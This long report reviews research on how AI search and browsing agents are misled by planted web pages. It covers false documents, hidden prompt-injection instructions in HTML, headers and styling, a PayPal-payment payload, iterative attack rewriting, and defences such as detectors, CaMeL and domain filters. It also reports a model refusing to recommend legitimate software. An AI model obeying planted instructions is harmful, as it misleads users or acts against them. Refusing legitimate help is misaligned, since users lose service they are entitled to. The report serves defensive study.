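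Extra documents added little here, which seems to conflict with SearchGEO. However, the documents in this test shared a style and a level of authority, whereas SearchGEO's planted pages looked like different kinds of source. A single document also misled these agents more than half the time, which left less room for others to add to the effect. Extra documents did matter on Gemini Deep Research, where adoption rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three. But Zhu and colleagues had to supply these documents as local files, which an agent may have reason to trust more than a stranger's web page.

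The models could recognise the documents as false when that was their only task. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with search tools all judged it misleading, and three of those models also powered the agents that later accepted its claims. They tested two remedies in DeerFlow that relied on this ability. One was a prompt instructing the agent to treat retrieved claims as unverified until it had corroborated them. The other was a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim.

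| Remedy | Reports that adopted the false conclusion, range across three models (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60 to 76 |
| Verification prompt | 37 to 57 |
| Checking agent | 20 to 58 |
| Both | 15 to 62 |

Combining the two remedies worked best for two of the models, but for the third, Intern-S1-Pro, it did worse than either remedy alone. The checking agent searched the same contaminated collection as the first agent, so it could find the false document again and take it as confirmation.

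### Does searching more protect an agent?

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) offer some support for longer research in *SafeSearch*. They added one unreliable page to real search results in 300 test cases and tried 17 models. The attack succeeded in 4.6% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in up to 90.5% with GPT-4.1-mini, depending on how the agent searched. Misinformation was most effective and planted instructions were least effective, as in SearchGEO. The rates are high partly because the researchers kept only cases that had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B.

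GPT-4.1-mini's 90.5% came from a set-up with a single fixed search. The rate fell to 77.8% when the model could search again, and to 57.4% in a research agent that planned several rounds. When Dong and colleagues allowed the model up to nine searches, the attack succeeded 74% of the time, but when they forced it to use all nine, the rate dropped to 37%. However, the unreliable page appeared only in the first search, so every later search returned clean results. An attacker who also planted pages for likely follow-up questions would weaken this protection.

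In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) tested whether agents notice a bad source. They replaced the search tool with a model that wrote one document for each query, and separately controlled whether the document looked trustworthy, was relevant and was true. Search-R1, a small open model trained to search, gave correct answers 78% to 80% of the time, whether its documents appeared to come from respectable sources or known fake-news sites. The documents were true, so using them did no harm, but the result suggests that the model gave little weight to the source. GPT-5-mini was more cautious. At its highest reasoning setting, it used up its 100 searches without answering in 63% of runs with disreputable sources, compared with 32% when the sources looked sound.

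Agents found it harder to reject false documents than irrelevant ones. DR-Tulu, an open research agent, answered incorrectly in 34% of runs when every document was off the subject and in 59% when every document was relevant but false. Prior knowledge gave some protection. One version of GPT-5-mini correctly answered 60% of a set of fairly easy questions drawn from Wikipedia, even though every relevant document was wrong. On questions the models could not answer from memory, accuracy fell almost to zero. Rousseau and colleagues gave the agent only one document per search, so these results don't show how well it would compare conflicting pages side by side.

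### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026, BBC reporter Thomas Germain planted a false article about himself. *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* describes how he spent 20 minutes on a post for his personal website that ranked the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists. He put himself first, citing a championship in South Dakota that never took place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking, though Claude was not fooled. The chatbots sometimes noted that the article might be a joke, and seemed to take it more seriously after Germain added the words "this is not satire".

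Germain's choice of subject made this easy. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's data showed essentially no searches for it, so his page had no competition. A Business Insider reporter later published a rival ranking with herself at the top, but it failed to displace him. In Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggests that by then several blog posts and his own BBC article, which called the claim false, had repeated it. If so, the debunking helped make the claim look as if it had several sources.

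Google told Germain that its ranking systems keep search results 99% free of spam and that the company was working on the problem. His test was a stunt on a trivial subject, but he also found AI answers about a medical product that drew on a fake study the product's maker had published.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

A much larger case involves Pravda, a network of about 150 websites. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that the sites republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). Researchers suspect the network of *LLM grooming*, or flooding the web with text so that models absorb it in training or find it in searches. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that they repeated the claims in 33% of answers, according to The Decoder.

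Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less disinformation when they put 13 prompts to four chatbots, working from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to the University of Technology Sydney's website (UTS, 2025). Alyukov and colleagues attribute those references to *data voids*, subjects on which few reliable pages exist, rather than to successful manipulation of the models. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, also conclude from a much larger audit that earlier work overstated the problem. When the leading chatbots did give the Kremlin's account, their answers cast doubt on it more than half the time.

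Other recent results are less reassuring. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of the 128 answers each model gave. The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by a Russian group under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

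Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. GDI deliberately picked subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, while Greene and Shapiro also asked general questions about Ukraine, a subject with plenty of good reporting. The risk is therefore small for someone who asks about the war in general and larger for someone who asks about an obscure invented scandal.

Language can matter as much as the subject. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analysed 18,263 AI answers during Latvia's 2026 election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states were cited in 34.6% of the Russian-language answers, 9.8% of the English ones and 4.0% of the Latvian ones, though some of these answers may have disputed the sources. The share did not rise before the vote, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants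 retrieve pages. A hostile state's site can reach voters through an assistant even if nobody designed the site to influence assistants.

### Can a prompt make an agent more sceptical?

The easiest response for developers is to add a warning to the agent's instructions. Chen and colleagues tested one based on guidance from OWASP, a software security non-profit. They told the agent to rank sources by reliability, require two or three independent sources for a claim, and treat everything it retrieved as possibly hostile. They also ran the same models inside OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, with near-default settings. All figures are attack success rates in percent.

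| Model | All attacks, no defence | All attacks, warning | All attacks, OpenClaw | Citation chain, no defence | Citation chain, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4 | 24.6 | 34.1 | 65.9 | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 61.4 | 45.5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4 | 6.1 | 13.6 | 45.5 | 25.0 |

The warning cut successful attacks by about two-thirds on MiniMax but by only a fifth on Gemini, where it did nothing against the citation chain. Requiring two or three sources offers little protection when an attacker has planted three. OpenClaw's effect was even less predictable. It made forged-authority attacks less successful on DeepSeek and MiniMax but raised their success rate on Gemini from 27% to 59%. A developer would therefore have to test each combination of model and software.

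SafeSearch reports a similar result. A reminder that some websites might be unreliable had little effect, while a separate model that screened the search results before the agent read them roughly halved the attack success rate. The screening model caught only 44% of the unreliable pages, even though Dong and colleagues had not tried to disguise them.

Scepticism can also lead an agent to reject a real product along with the fake ones. Chen and colleagues examined this without a defence prompt by asking which add-on to install in OpenClaw for ten tasks, such as booking travel or running a payroll.

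| Search results | Outcome | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Denied that OpenClaw or a suitable add-on was a legitimate option | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Clean | Gave no useful answer | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Three planted pages in agreement | Recommended the invented add-on | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The two most robust models in the main test thus failed in opposite ways. GPT-5.4-mini had endorsed almost no invented products in questions about supplements or VPNs, but here it gave the user the command to install a fake add-on every time. It may have rejected the earlier products based on its training data, which would have helped less with software that was new to it. The attack did not work on Claude Sonnet, but the model was also no help to users who wanted a real add-on.

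Claude's caution did not extend to every unfamiliar tool. In a smaller check on another agent and on ordinary developer tools, it did not reject any of the eleven legitimate products. In four of the OpenClaw tasks, Chen and colleagues replaced the risky action with a harmless one, such as summarising flight prices instead of booking a flight. Claude then stopped denying that the software was legitimate, but still gave no useful answer in three of the four.

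## What do instructions hidden in web pages do?

An instruction hidden in a page's code was the weakest attack in SearchGEO, with a success rate of 0.3%. Site owners publish such instructions anyway. When one works, it can replace the user's whole request, whereas a false fact changes only part of the answer.

### The first demonstrations

An attacker can leave instructions on a web page and wait for someone else's model to retrieve them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Not what you've signed up for* and named it indirect prompt injection, whereas early work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. They tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4-based assistant, by opening prepared files in the Edge browser, where the assistant could read the current page. Instructions on the page that a person could not see still changed the assistant's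 answers.

In one test, the hidden text instructed Bing Chat to leave out the New York Times. When asked for US headlines, Bing Chat linked to the newspaper but left it out of its summary. In one session it then claimed that the newspaper had lost its credibility, and cited an article about Twitter removing the newspaper's verification badge. Other prompts made it deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, summarise search results wrongly and include undisclosed advertising. Greshake and colleagues give no success rates but report that their prompts often worked on the first attempt.

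Suppose someone hides an instruction in the article about the Mill Street Bridge. The summary could then go wrong in several ways:

| Aim of the instruction | What the user might read |
|---|---|
| Promote | The bridge is closed, and RiverHop is the best app for avoiding it |
| Omit | The bridge is closed until spring, with no mention of the second inspection |
| Misattribute | A consultancy named in the hidden text discovered the cracks |
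| Send the user elsewhere | The article is out of date, and another site has the latest news |

An agent with more tools can do more harm. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes an attack that the security team at Brave, a browser maker, demonstrated on Perplexity's Comet. The user asked only for a summary of a web page, but text hidden on the page caused Comet to act on other sites, such as by fetching one-time passwords from the user's email.

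### Where people hide instructions

A web page contains a lot of text that browsers don't display. *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025) tested eight places to hide instructions in web pages that a model summarises: comments in the code, the description for search engines, image descriptions, labels for screen readers, script blocks, encoded attributes, hidden blocks of text, and transparent blocks of text. A server can also put an instruction in an *HTTP header*, a line of technical information it sends before the page.

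All of these exploit a difference between what a person sees and what software extracts. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), which studies the same problem in PDF files, cites a case in which an altered font displays one set of letters but a program that copies the text gets another.

### How common they are

The largest published count comes from Khodayari and colleagues. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. This covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (named servers, such as a newspaper's site). They also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected servers.

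The phrases matched 31,206 passages, but many came from tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. After grouping similar matches and checking them by hand, the researchers confirmed 15,387 instructions meant for a model.

| Source | Confirmed instructions | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 12,075 | 9,676 | 285 |
| Censys | 2,771 | 1,868 | 1,700 |
| Shodan | 541 | 178 | 155 |
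| Total, counting each host once | 15,387 | 11,722 | 2,042 |

Only the Common Crawl figures can show how common the practice is, because the other two searches looked specifically for matching servers. In Common Crawl, the practice appeared on about eight pages per million and one host in 87,000. The rate was lower among the 10,000 most popular sites and highest among those ranked between 100,000 and one million.

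Most of the instructions are copies of one another. Khodayari and colleagues grouped them into 363 templates, of which 54 account for 95% of the instructions. The most common, with 3,504 copies, is an instruction to return random numbers. Another, to repeat a fixed phrase, appears on 1,018 hosts, half of the total. The instructions also tend to stay in place. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction then.

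About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser never displays:

| Carrier | Instructions | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | 51.3 |
| Ordinary page elements, such as paragraphs | 4,608 | 29.9 |
| Structured data for search engines and other software | 1,996 | 13.0 |
| Comments in the code | 675 | 4.4 |
| Page titles and descriptions | 221 | 1.4 |

The researchers then opened the pages that had instructions in ordinary elements to see which ones a person could read. They found 236 visible instructions and 2,703 hidden by styling, such as white text on a white background, tiny type or another element placed on top. The rest had disappeared since the crawl or were on pages that would not load.

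About half of these instructions are in headers, which a tool that passes the model only the page's text will normally discard. Counting them therefore overstates the problem for summarisers.

### Who writes them, and why

Site operators wrote 80.6% of the instructions in Common Crawl. People who supplied content to a platform, such as employers posting job advertisements, wrote 17.6%, and 1.8% came from comments and other user posts. Khodayari and colleagues inferred each instruction's purpose from its wording. Some instructions have more than one purpose, so the figures for each purpose add up to more than the total.

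| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts | What the writer wants from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Random numbers, repeated words or other junk |
| Content protection | 4,093 | 1,795 | No reuse of personal details or copyrighted text |
| Bot detection | 3,096 | 245 | A telltale phrase or action that reveals an AI |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | A new task with no obvious purpose |
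| Reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Praise, citations, links or positive reviews |
| Data theft | 13 | 10 | Secret keys or the developer's instructions to the model |

The study classifies disruption as offensive, but many of these site owners are probably trying to protect their content. Of the 2,042 hosts, 1,864 are classified under disruption and 1,795 under content protection, so at least 1,617 are in both categories. Most likely, these owners don't want AI companies to collect their pages and try to spoil the result for those that do. A summariser working for an ordinary reader can encounter the same text.

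Instructions about reputation matter more for a summariser because they are written to change what the user reads or which source gets the credit. Of these, 542 are meant to force a citation. Nearly all of them use one template, which presents the page as the authoritative source on its subject, tells the model to distrust every other source and asks for a prominent citation. But 540 of the 541 pages containing them are on one host, so they are good evidence that one site tried this but not that the practice is widespread. The same is true of 1,262 instructions to send the user to a different site, which all came from a single host.

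### Why plain text can make matters worse

To test whether these instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues sampled 100 distinct ones, each on a real page, and had 13 models summarise every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. People read each answer and recorded whether the model had followed the instruction instead of summarising the page.

| Format given to the model | Instruction followed (%) | Model failed with an error (%) |
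|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the HTML code removed | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| HTML | 1.1 | 20.3 |
| Snapshot of the page's structure, taken from a browser | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2 | 25.8 |

Small models followed 8.0% of the instructions in plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups of models.

The errors occurred because HTML and raw responses were often too long for a model's context window. A model could not follow the instruction in a failed trial, but this explains only a little of the difference. Without the failed trials, the rate for HTML rises from 1.1% to about 1.4%, still roughly a third of the rate for plain text. The snapshots also had a rate of 1.1%, although they seldom caused errors.

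A better explanation is that a model can use the page's code as evidence that the instruction isn't part of the article. In the HTML of the bridge article, the instruction might sit inside a comment or a block marked as invisible. If a tool removes the code but keeps the words, the instruction appears between two paragraphs about the detour and looks much like the rest of the story.

Text extraction can also remove most hidden instructions if the tool deletes everything a browser would not display before converting the rest to text. A tool that only strips out the code keeps the hidden text but discards the evidence that it was hidden. To catch white-on-white text or text covered by a picture, the tool has to load the page and check what is visible, which makes the fetch slower.

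Proprietary models pointed out the hidden instruction in 25.1% of trials, and small models did so in 4.8%. In six cases, a model identified the instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

These rates apply to the crude instructions now on the web, many of which ask for random numbers in the middle of an unrelated page. A prompt written for a particular system can be much more effective. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test by the security company Forcepoint, in which hidden text changed the summaries produced by an undefended email tool. The 5,200 trials also tested models on a single task, so they don't show how a complete agent would behave.

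### Reports from Google and two security vendors

Google published its own scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. It searched for typical phrases, used Gemini to judge whether each one fitted the page around it, and had people review the results. The number of malicious instructions rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The post gives no totals, so the rise could be dozens of pages or thousands.

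Most of the instructions Google found were crude and seemed to come from individual site authors running experiments or playing pranks. Some were helpful, such as one for AI tools to add relevant context to their summaries. Others were meant to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading, or to make them delete the user's files. Google found few attempts to steal data, and no significant number that used the advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

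Two reports from security vendors have a more alarmed tone. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes thirteen cases. The most elaborate was a scam advertorial for "military glasses" with 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it as an advertisement. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack has fooled a working ad checker. The report also begins with a note instructing AI agents to treat its examples as educational.

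Sewani's April report for Forcepoint, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes a hidden footer that tells models to credit a named person and suggest contacting him about consulting. Another page uses nearly invisible text to send users to its own site, and a third cites copyright to make the model refuse to answer. The most serious gives step-by-step instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, aimed at any agent able to make one.

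Both companies sell protection against these attacks, and both reports advertise it. Their cases are real pages that others can check, but they are selected examples, so they don't show how common such pages are. The site with the PayPal instruction appears on both lists.

The reports disagree about how organised the people who write these instructions are. Sewani takes the shared wording on different sites as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found far more shared wording but no evidence of coordination, and people may be copying a well-known phrase. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares the Google and Forcepoint reports, notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

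Unit 42 reported that 37.8% of the instructions it detected were in visible text, whereas Khodayari and colleagues found only 236 visible instructions among 15,387 (about 1.5%). The thousands of headers in the larger study probably account for much of the gap.

### What the scans miss

All these counts are minimums. Common Crawl skips pages that require a log-in and sites that disallow crawlers, which excludes most social media. It would also miss instructions that a site sends only to AI agents, because its crawler would get the harmless version. Searches for fixed phrases miss instructions that are in images or worded unusually, and most of those in languages other than English.

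Pages collected from an agent's browsing suggest that the scans may miss many instructions. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Perplexity, started with pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The agent's filters had marked about 1.1 million different pages as suspicious, and three language models then classified 58,036 of these as containing an instruction meant to redirect the agent. That is five times as many pages as Khodayari and colleagues found. In about a quarter of the examples in the finished collection, the instruction was in a different language from the rest of the page, most often English.

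The true number may be lower, because the judges were a kind of model that often mistakes ordinary text for an attack. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by asking each model twice and requiring four votes out of six. They don't report how many pages the agent read, so their count can't be turned into a rate.

### Marking untrusted text and training models

Security specialists don't expect a complete solution to indirect prompt injection. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that it is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by The Record, sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever eliminate these attacks.

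One of the earliest defences is *spotlighting*, which means marking text that comes from outside. A developer can put markers around a page or insert an unusual character between all its words. Both methods require few resources, but they depend on the model treating marked text differently.

AI companies also train models to prioritise the developer and the user over anything in a retrieved page, and to resist known attacks. This has probably helped. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a selection of older test attacks failed every time, even without an added defence, because the underlying model was recent. The researchers then generated new attacks with a wider range of properties, and 17.5% succeeded.

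| Defence | Method | New attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.5 |
| SecAlign 70B | A model trained to ignore embedded instructions | 17.5 |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 20.0 |
| DeBERTa | A small classifier that flags attacks | 7.5 |
| PromptArmor | A language model that finds and removes attacks | 7.5 |
| CaMeL | Separates planning from untrusted data | 2.5 |

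All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 test cases, so MELON and no defence may differ by a single case. The defences' effect on ordinary work was much clearer. The agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor, 40% with DeBERTa and 27.5% with CaMeL.

A fixed set of attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker can revise a prompt that fails. Chen and colleagues built a program that tries an instruction from a real page on an agent in a sandbox. If it fails, the program examines why and rewrites it, repeating this until the attack works or the attempts run out. The original instructions succeeded on a few percent of tasks, while the revised ones succeeded on 78.8% on average across the agents tested, and 95.4% in the worst case.

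These figures give the share of attacks that succeeded after repeated attempts, so they are a poor guide to the risk from a page the agent happens to open. They better reflect the risk from a determined attacker who can practise on the same product before publishing the page.

### Detectors and false alarms

A *detector* is a separate model that examines a page before the agent uses it. BrowseSafe++ provides 38,675 pairs of pages for training and testing detectors. Each pair contains the same page with and without an instruction, so a detector can't score well just by learning which subjects or layouts are common among attacked pages.

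Chen and colleagues used the pairs to train BrowseSafe-Guard, two small detectors, one for text and one for screenshots. The training minimises this penalty:

L = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

Here f(x) is the detector's score for a page, x⁺ is the attacked page and x⁻ is its clean copy. The first part, binary cross-entropy (BCE), penalises wrong labels. The second penalises the detector if the attacked page doesn't outscore its copy by at least a margin m, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The function softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ) is close to zero when z is well below zero. If m is 1, the attacked page scores 3 and its copy scores 2.5, the second part is softplus(0.5), about 0.97. If the copy scores −3 instead, it is softplus(−5), less than 0.01.

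The false-alarm figures below are as published. The share of attacks caught is calculated from the published accuracy, false-alarm and F1 figures (F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms in one measure).

| Detector | Caught, HTML (%) | False alarms, HTML (%) | Caught, Markdown (%) | False alarms, Markdown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98 | 1.4 | 94 | 7.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97 | 14.3 | 97 | 15.1 |
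| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 | 22.7 | 98 | 19.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99 | 25.3 | 98 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80 | 4.0 | 77 | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 66.9 | 94 | 68.7 |

Most of the general models, which had no special training for this task, caught nearly all the attacks but also flagged many clean pages, perhaps because web pages are full of legitimate instructions such as "click here" and "enter your address". BrowseSafe-Guard did better, though its test pages came from the same collection as its training pages. It was noticeably weaker on Markdown than on HTML. The larger models did about equally well in both formats, so losing the page structure seems to affect their detection less.

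False alarms add up quickly when attacks are rare. If an agent reads ten clean pages for an answer and errors are independent, the chance that BrowseSafe-Guard flags at least one is about 13% in HTML and 54% in Markdown. With GPT-6 Astra as the detector, it is about 79% in HTML. At the rate found in Common Crawl, a million pages would include about eight real attacks, and BrowseSafe-Guard would flag about 13,500 clean pages in HTML. Ordinary pages may be easier to classify than the clean ones in this test, which all come from attacked pages. Even so, an agent that discarded every flagged page would lose far more clean pages than attacked ones. Removing only the suspicious passage would do less damage.

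Chen and colleagues found that some models recognised an instruction when asked to look for one, but followed the same instruction while working on a user's task. A separate detector helps because the software can act on its result before the agent reads the page.

### Separating the plan from the page

*CaMeL* (Capabilities for Machine Learning) limits what an instruction can do even if a model obeys it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, explains that it uses two models. The *planner* receives the user's request, which the system trusts, and writes a short program. The *quarantined model* reads the untrusted page and returns a value to that program, but cannot send instructions to the planner. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the bridge article and email the summary to Ana. The plan might be:

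```python
page = fetch(bridge_article)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this article", page)
send_email(to=contacts["Ana"], body=summary)
```

The planner writes these lines without reading the article, so nothing on the page can add a step or change the recipient. CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, fixed rules check these records and allow or deny the call. The rules could, for example, stop the program from sending private data to an address taken from a web page.

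*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach in a Microsoft system called FIDES. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and blocks consequential actions that untrusted data could have influenced. With suitable rules, it stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents.

The drawback is that many tasks become harder or impossible, as CaMeL's 27.5% completion rate shows. But *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

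Costa and colleagues help explain why summaries are a difficult case. They call a task *data independent* if the same series of actions and final response would be correct whatever the data contained. Forwarding an article to Ana can be data independent, because the program can pass the text along without any model reading it. Summarising the article is not, because the correct response depends on what the article says. A model has to read the page, so the page can influence what the model writes.

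In the example, a hidden instruction could therefore make the quarantined model write that the bridge is open. The program would still run as planned and send the false summary to the right person. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), which introduced CaMeL, says that the system doesn't defend against attacks that change only the text of a summary without leaking private data.

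A developer can reduce this risk by restricting what the quarantined model may return. If the user asks only when the bridge will reopen, the program can reject anything but a date, so an advertisement or a link would not get through. The date could still be wrong, and a restriction this tight would not work for a summary of the whole article.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls the missing property *judgment integrity*. An agent's decision should depend only on the user's request and the parts of the untrusted data that are relevant to it. An order to praise RiverHop, hidden in the bridge article, should have no effect. But a fabricated report that the bridge has reopened is relevant to the user's question, so an agent could meet this standard and still repeat the report.

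## Do blocklists, allowlists and source ratings keep bad pages out?

Developers can also try to keep out bad pages, such as the fabricated report about the Mill Street Bridge, with a list of sites, a credibility rating or a model that judges the page. How much this helps depends on how many bad pages an agent would otherwise read.

### What AI search cites without a filter

Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, put 11,500 queries to Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash in December 2025. For the 7,439 queries where all three returned sources, on average only 11% to 18% of the pages returned by either system in a pair were returned by both.

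| Sources | Google Search | AI Overviews | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources: share from the 1,000 most popular sites (%) | 37.8 | 36.5 | 27.9 |
| Top-ranked sources: share from those sites (%) | 52.7 | 40.0 | 32.6 |
| Questions about politicians: share with a medium or low credibility rating (%) | 10.6 | 11.4 | 15.0 |
| Questions about politicians: share with a low rating (%) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

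The ratings, from Media Bias/Fact Check, cover only about half of the sources on politicians, so the gap between Google Search and AI Overviews is too small to mean much. Gemini's sources look weaker. It cited the US Congress's website for 52 fewer politicians per hundred than Google Search did, and Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, for 13 more.

The mix of sources also varies between AI systems. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Google Search with four AI systems on 300 questions about consumer electronics. Social media made up 34% of Google's results, 8% of GPT-4o's citations and 1% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's. Companies' own sites made up 46% of Gemini's citations and 26% of Google's results. Blocking social media would therefore change little for Claude, but filtering out companies' self-promotion could matter a great deal for Gemini.

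Little-known sites are the hardest to filter. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 pages on 7,675 domains, and 59% of those domains appeared only once. A detector classed about 16% of the pages they could download as AI-generated, from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. AI-written pages can be accurate, so these figures don't measure how many pages were bad. Of the pages classed as AI-generated, 97% were outside the 25 most-cited domains, on sites that few people have reviewed.

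### Types of filter

Developers can filter sources at several points between the search and the answer:

| Filter | Where it acts | Who decides | How it goes out of date | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | In the search | The developer | New bad sites appear before anyone lists them | Unlisted bad sites get through |
| Allowlist | In the search | The developer or an institution | New good sites are missing, and a listed site can get worse | The agent loses every unlisted good page |
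| Credibility rating | In the ranking, or just after it | The organisation that rates sites | Sites change between reviews | Most sites have no rating |
| Instruction to prefer some sources | While the model chooses what to use | Whoever writes the prompt | A new model may respond differently | The model may not comply |
| Page classifier | After the fetch | Whoever trains it and sets its threshold | Writing styles and text generators change | Extra computation for every page, and mistakes |

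### Domain lists in search tools

OpenAI's Responses API lets developers allow up to 100 domains or block up to 100, with subdomains included. Anthropic accepts either kind of list but rejects a request that contains both. Entries in Anthropic's lists can include a path, such as example.com/blog, so a developer can block one part of a site. A very long list can make the search fail.

Google's domain filters vary by product. The *EnterpriseWebSearch* documentation gives a default limit of 2,000 excluded domains and describes a setting that blocks suspected phishing sites. The *Grounding API* page also shows a list of excluded domains, but neither page describes an allowlist. A reply in the Google developer forum thread *How to enable domain filtering in Gemini search grounding?* says that the Gemini API's standard search feature has no domain filter. Regulated businesses can use Google's *Web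 Grounding for Enterprise*, which searches a smaller index. Google offers it for its compliance controls, so the pages in that index may not have been checked for accuracy.

These limits are low compared with the number of unreliable sites. The 710 misinformation sites in Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' study of robots.txt files would not fit in OpenAI's blocklist. *CRED-1* (2026), an open credibility dataset for warning people about misinformation, has 2,672 domains, too many even for Google's default limit. Google's Safe Browsing service flagged only two of those domains, so a phishing filter is no substitute for a longer blocklist. Developers who need one have to filter the search results in their own software.

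A blocklist may also let blocked domains through. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that blocked domains appeared among the consulted sources in 13 of 213 tests. Another user could not reproduce the problem, and the developer did not see it again in two or three later runs. The fault may have been temporary, but anyone who relies on a blocklist can easily check the list of sources for blocked domains.

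Even a reliable blocklist may apply only to searches. Google Cloud's documentation for Claude describes blocking as an operator that excludes a site from the search query. The model might still reach the site through a link on another page, unless its fetch tool has its own blocklist.

### Ratings and page classifiers

NewsGuard, one of the best-known rating companies, employs journalists who score news sites from 0 to 100. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) explains that the score reflects nine criteria and describes the source as a whole, not the accuracy of any one article. A developer can discard sites that score below a threshold or rank them lower.

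Most sites an agent finds have no rating. Media Bias/Fact Check rates more than 9,200 sources, but *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) found that those ratings covered only 20.8% of the domains in ordinary search results and 18.7% of those in AI Overviews. The most important setting in a rating filter is therefore how it treats unrated sites. The system described in *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) gave every unlisted domain a trust score of 0.0 and kept only pages from domains that scored at least 0.7. With ratings as sparse as Media Bias/Fact Check's, the same rule would discard more than four-fifths of the domains in AI Overviews.

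Gaps in source ratings also affect audits. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) reports that only 0.7% of Perplexity's sources were non-credible, the best result among the assistants tested. But that figure excludes unrated domains, so it reveals little about obscure sites.

A page classifier judges the text itself, so it doesn't need a source rating, but its accuracy can drop on real web pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos's AI-text detector did very well on a prepared test set. They then tried it on 105 recent articles from seven sites that journalists and experts had identified as publishing AI-generated content. If all the articles were AI-written, the detector missed 31% of them. A classifier can also reject good pages. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) describes a system that vets sources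 before an agent writes its report, and warns that the system may block harmless content close to the borderline.

### Experiments with source filters

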